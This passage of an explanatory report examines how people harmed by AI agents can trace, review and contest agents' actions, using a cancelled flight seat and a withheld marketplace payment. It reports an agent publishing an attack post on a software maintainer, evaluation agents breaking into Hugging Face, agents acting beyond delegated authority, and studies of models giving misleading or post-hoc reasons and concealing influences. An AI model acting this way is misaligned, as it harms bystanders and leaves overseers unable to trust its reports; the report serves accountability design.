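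Ruth may not find out until she tries to check in, because the confirmation went to Daniel. She has nothing like Moffatt's screenshot, because the agent never sent her a message. She needs evidence of what Daniel typed, how the agent interpreted the booking and what command it sent to the airline. The travel company has most of this, but Ruth has no account there.

If she calls the airline, it can say it received a valid cancellation from the travel company. The travel company can say Daniel is its customer, or blame one of its suppliers.

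By then it may be too late to restore her seat. If the flight still has room, the travel company can buy her another seat. If it is full, Ruth may miss the wedding, and a refund to Daniel's card will not make up for that.

The builder in the washing machine example is in a similar position to Ruth. He lost a day's work when the insurer's agent cancelled him, although he had made no claim and may never have heard of the agent.

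### Seven stages from permission to challenge

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) follows one action through seven stages, from the permission to take it to the chance to challenge it. This method can show where the protection for someone like Ruth fails. The last column of the table applies the paper's questions to her case.

| Stage | Question | Ruth's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and for which people? | Daniel could change his own seat, but nobody checked whether he could give up Ruth's |
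| Action | Which step had the consequence? | Cancelling the whole booking |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the result? | The travel company's logs, which Ruth cannot see |
| Checkpoint | When could someone still have stopped it? | Just before the cancellation |
| Validation | What independent evidence was there to check the action against? | The airline's booking record, which listed two passengers |
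| Recovery | How can someone repair the damage? | By restoring the seat, buying another or compensating her |
| Contestation | How can the person affected get a review? | Through a contact and a reference number that work without Daniel's account |

A system can have a safeguard at every stage and still fail Ruth. If the agent only asks Daniel "Shall I proceed?" at a checkpoint, he will probably say yes because he thinks only his own seat is changing. The question would work much better if it named both passengers and said that Ruth would lose her seat. A second AI model that checks the change would need the airline's record, because the agent's summary, "Moved Daniel to the morning flight", does not mention Ruth.

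Asking for approval at every step would also work badly, because people start approving requests without reading them. Shi and DiFranzo suggest concentrating checks on actions that are hard to repair. They classify effects by whether someone can reverse them, pause them, compensate for them or do none of these. The travel agent could search for flights without asking anyone, but it should get a clear answer before cancelling a seat that the airline may resell.

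Designers also need to consider what happens after the action. Restoring a deleted file does not recall copies that other people have downloaded, and restoring Ruth's booking in the travel company's database does not take her seat back from the person who has bought it.

### What public documents say about these stages

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents released since 2020 to see how well agent developers and researchers describe such protections. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough detail to study, so the sample does not represent agents in general. One person judged whether each document described a protection clearly or only partly.

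| Protection | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| An independent check | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery from a harmful effect | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the protection did not apply to one document. The standard for a clear description was fairly strict. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form did not count as a way to contest an action unless the document also described a review. Only the paper by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues on designing contestable AI clearly described a way to contest an action, and it does not describe a working agent.

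The documents often discussed agents' effects on other people, thirty of them clearly, but rarely described how those people would learn of an agent's action or challenge it.

These figures cover only what developers and researchers make public, not which protections exist. A travel company may have a good complaints team that no technical document mentions. Many of the research papers also describe tests in which an agent changes bookings for simulated customers, who don't need a way to appeal. The 17 other documents are probably better evidence about agents in use. The pattern there is similar, though the sample is small: nine described traces clearly, none described recovery and one described a way to contest. A second person might have classified some of the "partial" cases differently.

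Still, even an excellent complaints process will not help Ruth if the travel company mentions it only in Daniel's account, where she cannot find it.

### When nobody knows who runs the agent

Ruth knows which airline to call, but Scott Shambaugh did not know whom to contact when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him in February 2026. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python software library matplotlib, had rejected the agent's code because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. A few days after the post, nobody had admitted to running the agent, and he wrote of "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it (Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

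The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh, but anonymously. In a later post, Shambaugh reports that the operator called the agent a "social experiment" and denied telling it to attack him or reading its post before it went up. The operator had used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack, without explaining why.

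No outsider can confirm this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretending to be an AI wrote it.

The post also caused wider damage that deleting it would not have reversed. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. A news site covered the story using quotations that AI had invented and attributed to him, and later took the article down.

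Large organisations can have the same difficulty. In 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that nothing in the traffic showed OpenAI was responsible. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged. The paper points out that the victim sees what an agent does, while the company hosting the model knows whose account is using it, and neither can easily match its information with the other's.

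### Giving agents an identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its maintenance history. An agent's identifier could point to the organisation that runs it, earlier incidents and any other agents it started. Anyone who received the identifier would know whom to contact if the agent malfunctioned.

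In Ruth's case, the airline would receive the agent's identifier because the agent dealt with the airline's system. Ruth would get it only if the airline passed it on. To locate her case, she also needs a reference for the cancellation itself, because the same agent may have handled many bookings.

Identifiers help mainly after something has gone wrong. Authenticated delegation could stop some mistakes earlier, by letting the airline check the agent's authority before it obeys. Under the scheme that South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose, the agent would carry three digital credentials:

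- one that identifies Daniel;
- one that identifies the agent;
- one, signed by Daniel, that links the other two and can state what the agent may do, when its authority expires and how to check whether he has withdrawn it.

The scheme extends OAuth 2.0, a standard people already use to let one app read their calendar in another. If Daniel's credential allowed the agent to change only his seat, the airline's system could refuse to cancel Ruth's. But if the credential allowed the agent to "manage this booking", the cancellation would go through, because the booking included both of them. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want permissions to cover particular people as well as accounts.

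A person, or possibly an AI model, also has to translate Daniel's request into those limits. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received, but it cannot correct the mistake if a model gave the agent too much authority to begin with.

Governments and companies are taking up parts of this idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limited-scope credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several industry schemes for shopping agents. Google's records the customer's permission as a signed mandate and returns a receipt, while Visa's lets shops verify an agent. These schemes should help Daniel dispute a purchase he never authorised, but they do less for Ruth, who gave no mandate and would get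 no receipt.

### Privacy, cost and false blame

An identifier that follows an agent everywhere could reveal a great deal about the person using it. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could use such identifiers to track people, as they do with cookies, and that hackers or governments could obtain the list connecting identifiers to users. Authenticated delegation has a similar weakness. If Google confirms an agent's credentials at every website, Google can see which websites the agent visits. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, but this makes the system more complicated.

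With identifiers, people may also have to authorise an agent separately with every airline, hotel and bank. If criminals can copy an identifier, an innocent person may have to prove that their agent was not involved. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials rather than a universal requirement, and think identifiers are most justified where agents make financial transactions or contact people.

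Much of the privacy problem disappears when a company runs the agent, because Ruth can complain without Daniel's name or his conversation with the agent. She needs the travel company's name, the basis for the cancellation and somewhere to send her complaint.

Holding an operator to account is harder when the operator is a private person. Shambaugh had a strong reason to want the operator's name, but publishing it could have exposed that person to serious harassment. He found clues to the operator's location but did not share them because he did not want a witch hunt. Chocron and colleagues suggest that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could ask the model's host to trace an agent after a complaint. The host could then warn the operator or stop the agent without telling the victim who the operator was. This would not work if the operator ran the model entirely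 on their own computer.

### Why the deployer should answer first

Knowing which company runs an agent helps only if that company has to respond. The law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, provides a partial basis for requiring a response. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business that leads a customer to reasonably believe its representative can make a deal may have to honour that deal, even if it never gave the representative that authority. South and colleagues note that courts have yet to settle how such rules apply to AI agents.

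The rule has limits even for customers. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%. The company cancelled the order, which was worth thousands of pounds. It is hard to argue that someone who had to work so hard for the discount reasonably believed the chatbot could offer it.

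Apparent authority does not fit Ruth's case, because it protects people who relied on what an agent appeared able to do, and she did not rely on the agent for anything. Moffatt's claim would not fit either, since it depended on believing misleading information. She might have a claim against the airline under her ticket, or against the travel company for carelessness, but both would probably be harder to prove.

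*Moffatt* does support the simpler principle that a company cannot escape responsibility by automating its work. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, connects the decision to an earlier American case in which the insurer State Farm was bound by what its computer had done. If a company is responsible for what its software says and what its computer does, it is difficult to see why it should not also be responsible for what an AI agent says and does.

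The travel company should therefore have to answer Ruth's complaint, whichever supplier caused the mistake. The company chose to use the agent, decided what it could do without approval and has most of the records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that someone can act without first identifying a single culprit. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) adds that whoever answers must justify the decision as well as explain it.

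This could be hard on a small travel company that paid for a model's mistake it could not have foreseen. But the company can negotiate with its suppliers about who bears such losses, or buy insurance, whereas Ruth had no say in those contracts. The company also won't always bear the final cost of answering her. If Daniel had told the agent to cancel both seats, the company could show Ruth that the agent followed his instruction, and might be able to recover from him whatever it paid her.

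If Daniel had used an agent running on his own laptop, there would be no travel company to ask, and the only organisation Ruth could reach would be the airline, which carried out the cancellation. The airline could reduce the risk by emailing every passenger on a booking and waiting an hour for objections before releasing their seats. The delay would annoy some customers and might occasionally lose the airline a sale, but Ruth could have replied that she still wanted to fly.

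## What an agent should record, and what reasons it can truthfully give

Ruth would have had a better case against the travel company if she could have seen a good record of how its agent cancelled her seat. People in the earlier cases and examples also lacked some particular piece of information:

- Robodebt letters gave a yearly income, but not the fortnights to which the department would assign it.
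- Some doctors in the WISeR pilot got blank letters or none, so they could not tell which document to send.
- Uber could not show what its reviewers had done in three drivers' cases.
- Social media platforms often failed to send dispute bodies the post in question.
- The loan applicant's notice left out the other woman's default.
- Colorado's statute does not clearly require the letting company to record which court entries its agent opened.

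A reviewer needs a record of what the agent did, what evidence it used, which version of which rule it applied, who authorized it to act, and what doubts or alternatives it noted. If any of these is missing, the reviewer has to rely on the deployer's account of it.

### Recording what actually happened

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from how English courts review officials. The courts mostly ask whether the official followed a proper process, such as considering everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and not whether the result was right. The paper calls an automated process "reviewable" if its records allow the same kind of examination. The records should cover commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. A bad refusal may result from a mistake in the purchase contract or the training data,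 and an explanation of the model would not reveal that mistake.

They want organisations to record only information that is relevant to whoever will review it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. The records should also describe what people and software actually did, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

An agent's records should also cover the outside conditions relevant to its decisions. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) discusses Lufthansa, whose fares rose by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first responded that its pricing algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority cleared the airline, but said that the use of an algorithm made no difference. The relevant questions were whether cheaper seats had sold out and whether prices were comparable with earlier years.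 Answering them requires a history of seat availability and prices, as well as the version of the software in use at the time.

Some of this information is the same for thousands of decisions. Caputo proposes that government agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A private deployer could do the same, and each decision record could cite the right version.

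Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of individual records open. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes one for decisions that were open to doubt. He calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites do four things:

- explain why the decider reached the result;
- see the limits of what the result means;
- work out the decision again, or see why that is impossible;
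- challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. If a record leaves any question unanswered, the reader can't use the record in at least one of those ways. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong, because it helps someone find the mistake.

### What ordinary logs leave out

An ordinary agent log lists the software tools the agent used, in order, with times and results. This is useful because, as *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out, an explanation of an agent has to cover its sequence of actions as well as its final output. But the log may not include the rule the agent was applying, who authorised it, or how anyone could object.

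Even the record of an agent's actions may lack important details. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a draft internet standard that sets seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. They include the action requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A marketplace could meet that minimum by recording that its agent withheld a seller's money, but not how much.

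Records of approval can be just as weak as evidence. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" before one email, but the firm's permission server has no record of approval for sending that attachment to that recipient. An approval is much better evidence if it covers the exact details of the action.

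The agent's own software usually also writes the log. A digital signature can help show that nobody changed the entries later, but it cannot reveal an action that the software never logged. Zhao reports an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in such logs. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before so that later changes are detectable, detected none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28. A marketplace could get a similar check by having its payment system independently record every hold.

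The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under a 2026 amendment, this requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But as Zhao notes, the requirement does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

### A seller loses US$4,200

Suppose Nadia sells headphones for US$70 a pair on an online marketplace. On 4 November 2026, the brand's owner complains that they are counterfeit. The marketplace's AI agent reads the complaint, checks Nadia's orders and invoices, withholds US$4,200 and suspends her listing.

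The first ten rows of this record answer Brandes's questions. The last three add the alternatives, the system version and the timing.

| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What is the claim, and who made it? | The brand owner claims that the headphones in listing L-208 are counterfeit. |
| Why was it open to doubt? | The pair the brand owner bought had no serial number, but the agent could not examine it. Two buyers complained of poor sound, which could be an ordinary fault. |
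| What evidence did the agent use? | The complaint and its photographs; 60 orders from 5 October to 3 November; one invoice for 40 pairs, dated 12 August. The agent searched only the invoices attached to L-208. |
| Who decided? | The agent. The head of seller risk has authorised it to withhold up to US$5,000 for 14 days. No person approved this hold. |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Counterfeit policy 7.3, section 4. If a brand owner's test purchase appears counterfeit and the seller's invoices cover fewer items than she sold, withhold 30 days' takings for the item and suspend the listing. Nadia sold 60 pairs and the invoice covers 40. |
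| What was the result, and how long does it last? | US$4,200 withheld (60 × US$70) and L-208 suspended until 18 November. Other listings stay open. |
| What does it not establish? | That the headphones are counterfeit, or that Nadia knew. |
| What does it depend on? | The complaint remaining in place, and Nadia having no other invoices for these headphones. |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The count, yes. Another reader might interpret the photographs differently. |
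| How can Nadia challenge it? | By sending evidence to the seller appeals team, which can release the money and restore the listing. |
| What alternative did the agent note? | Withholding US$1,400, for the 20 pairs without an invoice. Section 4 does not allow a partial hold. |
| Which system acted? | Agent 5.2, with the model version and instructions in use that day. |
| When? | Record completed at 14:02:10; money withheld at 14:02:15. |

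The marketplace can write Nadia's notice from this record, and every sentence should have an entry behind it:

| Sentence in the notice | Entry that supports it |
|---|---|
| "We have withheld US$4,200, your takings from 60 orders between 5 October and 3 November, and suspended listing L-208." | Result; evidence |
| "The brand owner bought a pair from you and complained that it was counterfeit because it had no serial number." | Claim; doubt |
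| "Section 4 of our counterfeit policy requires a hold if a test purchase appears counterfeit and your invoices cover fewer items than you sold." | Rule |
| "We found one invoice, dated 12 August, for 40 pairs. We searched only the invoices attached to this listing." | Evidence |
| "We have not established that your headphones are counterfeit." | What the result does not establish |
| "An AI agent made this decision, and no person has reviewed it." | Who decided |
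| "The hold and suspension end on 18 November." | Result |
| "If you have other invoices or evidence, send them to the seller appeals team, which can release your money and restore the listing." | Challenge |

Nadia can see the mistake at once. She had attached another invoice, for 50 pairs of the same headphones, to an old listing that never made a sale. The reviewer adds 50 to 40 and gets 90, more than the 60 she sold. Section 4 therefore no longer justifies the hold, and the reviewer can lift it without knowing anything about how the model works. A person can still look into the missing serial number.

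"We detected suspected counterfeit activity" would also have been true, but Nadia might have answered it with a page of five-star reviews, which would not have addressed the missing invoice.

### When a complete record is blank or false

Brandes tested his format by making 164 faulty copies of three invented records, with one fault in each copy. A basic check for required sections rejected the 51 copies that were missing one and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record whose 19 main answers were all blank. Three further checks caught the remaining faults, but Brandes designed both the checks and the faults, so the test does not show how well the checks would work on real records.

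Two other records passed every check. In one, Brandes had rewritten a disagreement among the people labelling a piece of data as a unanimous vote. Checking the record alone could not have exposed this, but comparing it with the labelling platform's log would have. The other was an accurate record of a mistake. Software had applied a rule to a change made before a clinical trial began enrolling patients, but the rule covered changes made after enrolment began. Anyone who compared the dates in the record with the rule could see the error.

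He also examined 25 real statements of reasons from the EU's public database of moderation decisions, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled in the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". In the best statement, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension because the extension requested two named permissions it did not use.

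The sample was small, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes then checked. Platforms may also have told the users more. But the finding supports his warning that "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer". A marketplace should have people read a sample of its records and look for identical wording in cases that ought to differ.

### Why asking the agent afterwards proves little

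If the reviewer asks the agent why it withheld the money, the agent will probably give a fluent answer, but it will be writing a new explanation from whatever information is available to it then. The marketplace may also have replaced the model since the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, and that they may give misleading reasons to please the person asking.

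The answer can still give the reviewer something to check. If the agent mentions an earlier complaint about Nadia, the reviewer can look in the log to see whether the agent opened it. But a record that it did would not prove that the complaint led to the hold.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation requested a week later, but it can leave out something that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on applications for jobs, loans and university places. It compared their decisions on two versions of each application that differed in one feature. It then looked for features that changed decisions significantly but that the model gave as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

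Religion was one such feature in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as too serious in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one application.

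The effects in the hiring test were also small, about three to five percentage points, and the models did mention many other features that influenced them. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Other researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model acknowledges using it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight (downloadable) models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its hidden reasoning but not in the answer shown to users. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A marketplace should therefore save the agent's hidden reasoning for the reviewer as well as its summary, although the hidden reasoning also sometimes omits what influenced the decision.

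Sometimes a model settles on an answer before it starts to write out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before the written reasoning began, and could change the answer by altering that activity. When they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support it or gave reasons that did not lead to that answer.

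The problem may be worse for agents that handle a lot of information. *TriEx* (2026) compared the reasons that AI poker players gave with their moves and with measures such as the odds. Contradictory or implausible reasons became much more common once the players had to consider shared cards on the table and a longer history of bets.

An earlier study, summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), found that three models trained to reason at length gave substantially more accurate accounts of what had influenced them than comparable models without that training, though it tested only one kind of hint. Most of these experiments use test questions, games or invented applications, so a reviewer cannot use them to estimate how often a particular marketplace's agent gives false reasons.

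### Fixing the reasons before the agent acts

A deployer can avoid much of this problem by making the agent state its grounds before it acts and having other software check them. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording these grounds and a rule that an agent may not make any lasting change until it has written a record that includes a verdict. The record covers the agent's claim, its evidence, what is missing and any tests the claim failed. Separate software then decides whether to allow the action, and blocks it if the record is incomplete.

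Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A forecast gives a boat a 92% chance of reaching stranded residents through a northern channel. But the forecasting model has little data on such conditions, so the system holds the boat back and sends a drone to look. The drone finds debris, so the system adds a new version of the record, keeps the old one and sends the boat another way.

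The example contains no experimental evidence that TRACE improves decisions. Chang and Chang also accept that their checks can confirm that a record is consistent but not that it is true. Brandes points out that the format has no fields for how long a result lasts or how to challenge it, so a marketplace would have to add them.

In Nadia's case, the payment system could be set to withhold money only after it had received the record and counted the orders and invoices itself. If the invoices had covered her sales, it would have blocked the hold, whatever led the model to propose it. The marketplace could then truthfully tell Nadia that it would have withheld nothing if the invoices it found had covered the headphones she sold. It could not honestly claim to know that the missing invoices led the model to propose the hold, but she does not need to know that to contest it.

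This statement could be true and still hide the mistake, just as the loan applicant's counterfactual explanation hid the default, so Nadia's notice also has to include where the agent searched. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues for checking an agent's beliefs against its evidence before it acts on them. A check at the search stage might have caught the missing invoice before the agent withheld anything.

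In any appeal, the marketplace should have to defend its decision on the grounds in the record, as *Chenery* required of a public agency. Brandes cites a 2020 ruling in which the U.S. Supreme Court let agencies elaborate later on their original reasons but not add new ones. The marketplace could explain why a missing serial number is suspicious, but could not cite Nadia's late deliveries instead.

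Checking reasons in advance works best when the rule is precise. Suppose the policy instead let the agent withhold money whenever it found a complaint "credible". The agent might find complaints more credible when the seller had a foreign name, and still give a sensible reason every time. The marketplace could not detect this from any single record. It would have to test the agent as Arcuschin and colleagues did, by giving it the same file with different names.

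### Officials make up reasons too

People also invent respectable reasons for decisions they have already made. Chang and Chang cite Mercier and Sperber's argument that human reasoning evolved mainly for making and judging arguments with other people, rather than for finding the truth on one's own. An official who refuses an applicant out of dislike can still write impeccable reasons for the refusal. So it may seem unfair to expect an agent to reveal what really drove its decision.

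Administrative law lets someone else compare officials' stated reasons with the evidence, rather than relying on officials to understand their own minds. An agent's reasons should be checked in the same way.

A hidden bias in a model can do more damage than one in an official, because the same model may decide every case. It is also easier to test for, because a marketplace can show its agent the same file thousands of times with only the name changed, whereas an official would probably notice the second time.

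### Privacy, fraud and reluctant staff

Nadia's record depends on orders from 60 buyers, whose names, addresses and messages have little to do with the dispute. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records can expose people if the records leak, and may attract interest from police or surveillance agencies. Recording too much can also make it harder for a reviewer to find the facts they need. The marketplace could put only order numbers, dates and totals in the record, and let the reviewer open an order when necessary. It should also log who looks at the records.

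Linking to evidence instead of copying it works only if the evidence is still there. The marketplace should keep the evidence until the time for appeals has passed and any appeal has ended. If the marketplace can reopen a case against Nadia after three years, she should still be able to get the evidence then. Otherwise she would be like the Robodebt recipients who had to prove their old earnings. Once nobody can reopen the case, the marketplace can delete the personal details and keep a shorter record for spotting repeated errors.

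Some information belongs to other people. If the notice gave the order number of the test purchase, Nadia could identify the brand investigator's account. A dishonest seller could then send genuine headphones to that account and fakes to everyone else. But the reviewer needs the number to check that the suspicious pair came from Nadia.

Fraudsters could also learn from the reasons. A seller of fakes who reads Nadia's notice will know to produce more invoices. But an honest seller needs the same information to respond, so the marketplace should disclose that it compares invoices with sales, but keep private how it detects forged invoices. If those detection methods influenced a decision, the reviewer should see the results.

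Staff may resist too. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, and one described staff changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. Keeping every old version would make that much harder to hide. Having software fill in the times, amounts and documents would also help, so that staff write only the parts that need judgement.

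### One record, three views

Nadia, the reviewer and an auditor who checks the whole system need different amounts of detail. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each kind of reader a separate view, linked to the same action identifier and the same underlying record. For Nadia's case, the views could look like this:

| Information | Nadia | Reviewer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, rule and calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all cases |
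| Nadia's orders and invoices | Yes | Yes | In sampled cases |
| Brand owner's complaint | Without the test order number | In full | In sampled cases |
| Agent's log and hidden reasoning | The list of what it searched and opened | In full | In sampled cases |
| Fraud-detection methods | No | What they found in this case | In full |
| Tests of the agent and changes between versions | No | Known faults in this version | In full |

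If staff wrote these accounts separately, the accounts could contradict one another. Staff might cite the missing invoices in the notice but an old complaint in the reviewer's file, and Nadia would then contest the wrong reason. Producing all three accounts from one record makes that much less likely.

A shorter view can leave out too much. Brandes found that the EU's moderation database has no field for how to challenge a decision, although platforms must give that information to the user. The marketplace should therefore check whether Nadia's view alone lets her understand the hold and its limits, repeat the count and challenge the hold. Where confidentiality prevents her from checking something, the reviewer should check it for her. For instance, Nadia cannot confirm that the headphones in the brand owner's photographs came from one of her 60 orders, but the reviewer can look up the test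 purchase.

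## How appeal routes compare, and how to build one for agents

Nadia's second invoice can settle her case in minutes, but only if she appeals, someone with authority reads the appeal, and the answer comes before the two-week hold ends. The appeal routes in the earlier cases varied widely on these points. A blank cell means there is no comparable figure.

| Case | Who could contest | Main cost or time limit | Effect paused? | Who reviewed | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Did results change later decisions? |
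|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Anyone with a debt | Finding pay records up to five years old | Not reliably | The department, then a tribunal | | | Not until November 2019 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Patient or doctor | Waiting for treatment | No | The insurer, then automatically an outside body | 11.5% | 80.7% | Not reported |
| WISeR | Patient or doctor, after Medicare denies a claim | Treatment that Medicare may not pay for | No | The same contractor, for resubmitted requests | | | Not reported |
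| Uber | Drivers | Going to court or a regulator | No | Uber's staff, then judges | | | Uber later stopped the practice |
| EU platforms, internal complaints, late 2025 | The user, or whoever reported the post | Free, for at least six months | No | The platform | | 39.1% | Not reported |
| EU platforms, external disputes, late 2025 | The same people | Free | No | An independent body | About 1 per 1,800 rejected complaints | 85.5%, many by default | Platforms need not comply |
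| US credit refusals | The applicant | 60 days to request a free credit report | No | The credit agency | | | Other lenders see the corrected file |
| Colorado, from 2027 | The person refused | Up to 120 days' wait | "Where possible", in draft rules | A trained person at the company | | | Not required |
| Air Canada | The customer | A C$125 fee and 15 months | No | A tribunal | | | Not reported |

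Because these routes rarely pause a decision, the wait can harm people even when they win. Medicare Advantage patients who appeal a denial of post-hospital care often spend five or six days waiting in hospital, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care*, and a longer stay can raise the risk of infections and falls.

Only Medicare Advantage has both an appeal rate and an overturn rate for its original decisions, and even there we can learn little from the two rates about most of the denials.

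### What an overturn rate leaves unknown

Multiplying the two Medicare Advantage rates shows that insurers reversed 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3% of all their denials in 2024. To find out how many denials would fall if someone reviewed every one, we would also need to know u, the share of unappealed denials that a reviewer would reverse:

share of all denials reversed = 9.3% + (88.5% × u)

The share of denials that were wrong could range from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was sound (u = 0), to 97.8%, if none was (u = 1). Out of 4.1 million denials, that is about 380,000 to about 4 million.

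The evidence is mixed on whether people appeal when they have a strong case. If they do, unappealed denials are no more likely to be overturned than appealed ones, and the upper limit of the range drops to 80.7%. KFF's figures for traditional Medicare in 2022 fit this assumption. People appealed only 1.5% of refusals of medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, but they appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance trips and won 26.3%. The Medicare Advantage insurers fit it less well, because in 2024 Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, 51%.

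A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that an insurer may reverse a denial, even when the doctor has supplied no missing document, because losing before the independent reviewer would hurt its quality rating.

Finding out about unappealed denials requires checking a random sample of them. For Medicare Advantage, HHS OIG randomly sampled 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. The reviewers objected to 33 of 247 denials, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Critics of the insurers often cite the resulting 13% error rate.

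That figure removes most of the uncertainty. People appealed about 7.5% of denials in 2019. If 13% of all denials were wrong, then wrong denials that nobody appealed make up between 5.5% of all denials (if every appealed denial was wrong) and 13% (if none was). Dividing by the 92.5% that nobody appealed gives an error rate of between 6% and 14% for unappealed denials. This is a rough estimate, because a sample of 247 could easily be off by four percentage points and the audit covered a single week. The rate is far below the roughly 80% that the overturn rate would suggest, but it still means that a great many patients were wrongly denied and did not appeal.

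AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the audit gave a misleading impression because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. But the approval rate doesn't measure how often refusals are right, which is what a patient who has been refused wants to know.

### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

The United States has run random checks like this on unemployment benefits since 2001. Every week each state samples the claims it has denied. Over a year it must collect 150 denials of each of three types: the worker had earned too little to qualify, lost the job in a way that rules out benefits (by resigning without good cause, for instance), or failed some other condition, such as looking for work. Every state has the same quota, however many claims it handles. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) confirms that the checks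 continue.

State investigators who are independent of the original decision then reconstruct each case. They can question the worker, the employer and others, so they may find evidence that the first official never had. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for an organisation that campaigns for workers, reports the government's results for 2023. The last column of the table below is calculated from these figures.

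| Reason for denial | Estimated denials | Improper | Share of improper denials that led to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little earned | 1.43 million | 11.3% | 66% |
| How the job ended | 1.41 million | 11.1% | 42% |
| Another condition | 3.30 million | 12.9% | 48% |

Investigators examined fewer than 23,000 cases, or about four in every thousand, and estimated that about 743,000 of 6.1 million denials were improper.

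Many of the workers in the sample got no money even after an investigator sided with them. Some were ineligible for another reason. Others had stopped filing weekly claims after the denial, apparently unaware that they would be paid only for weeks they had claimed. In some cases, the state's finality rules prevented anyone from reopening the decision. A deployer that samples its agent's decisions should first make sure it can reopen them, and its notices should tell people what they must keep doing in the meantime.

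The checks can also locate a fault. When a worker's earnings in the standard period are too low, many states must also look at a more recent period. Denials were improper 56% of the time when a state had recalculated a worker's earnings without looking at another period, compared with 6% when it had made no recalculation. A deployer that found such a gap between two groups of its agent's decisions would know which group to investigate first.

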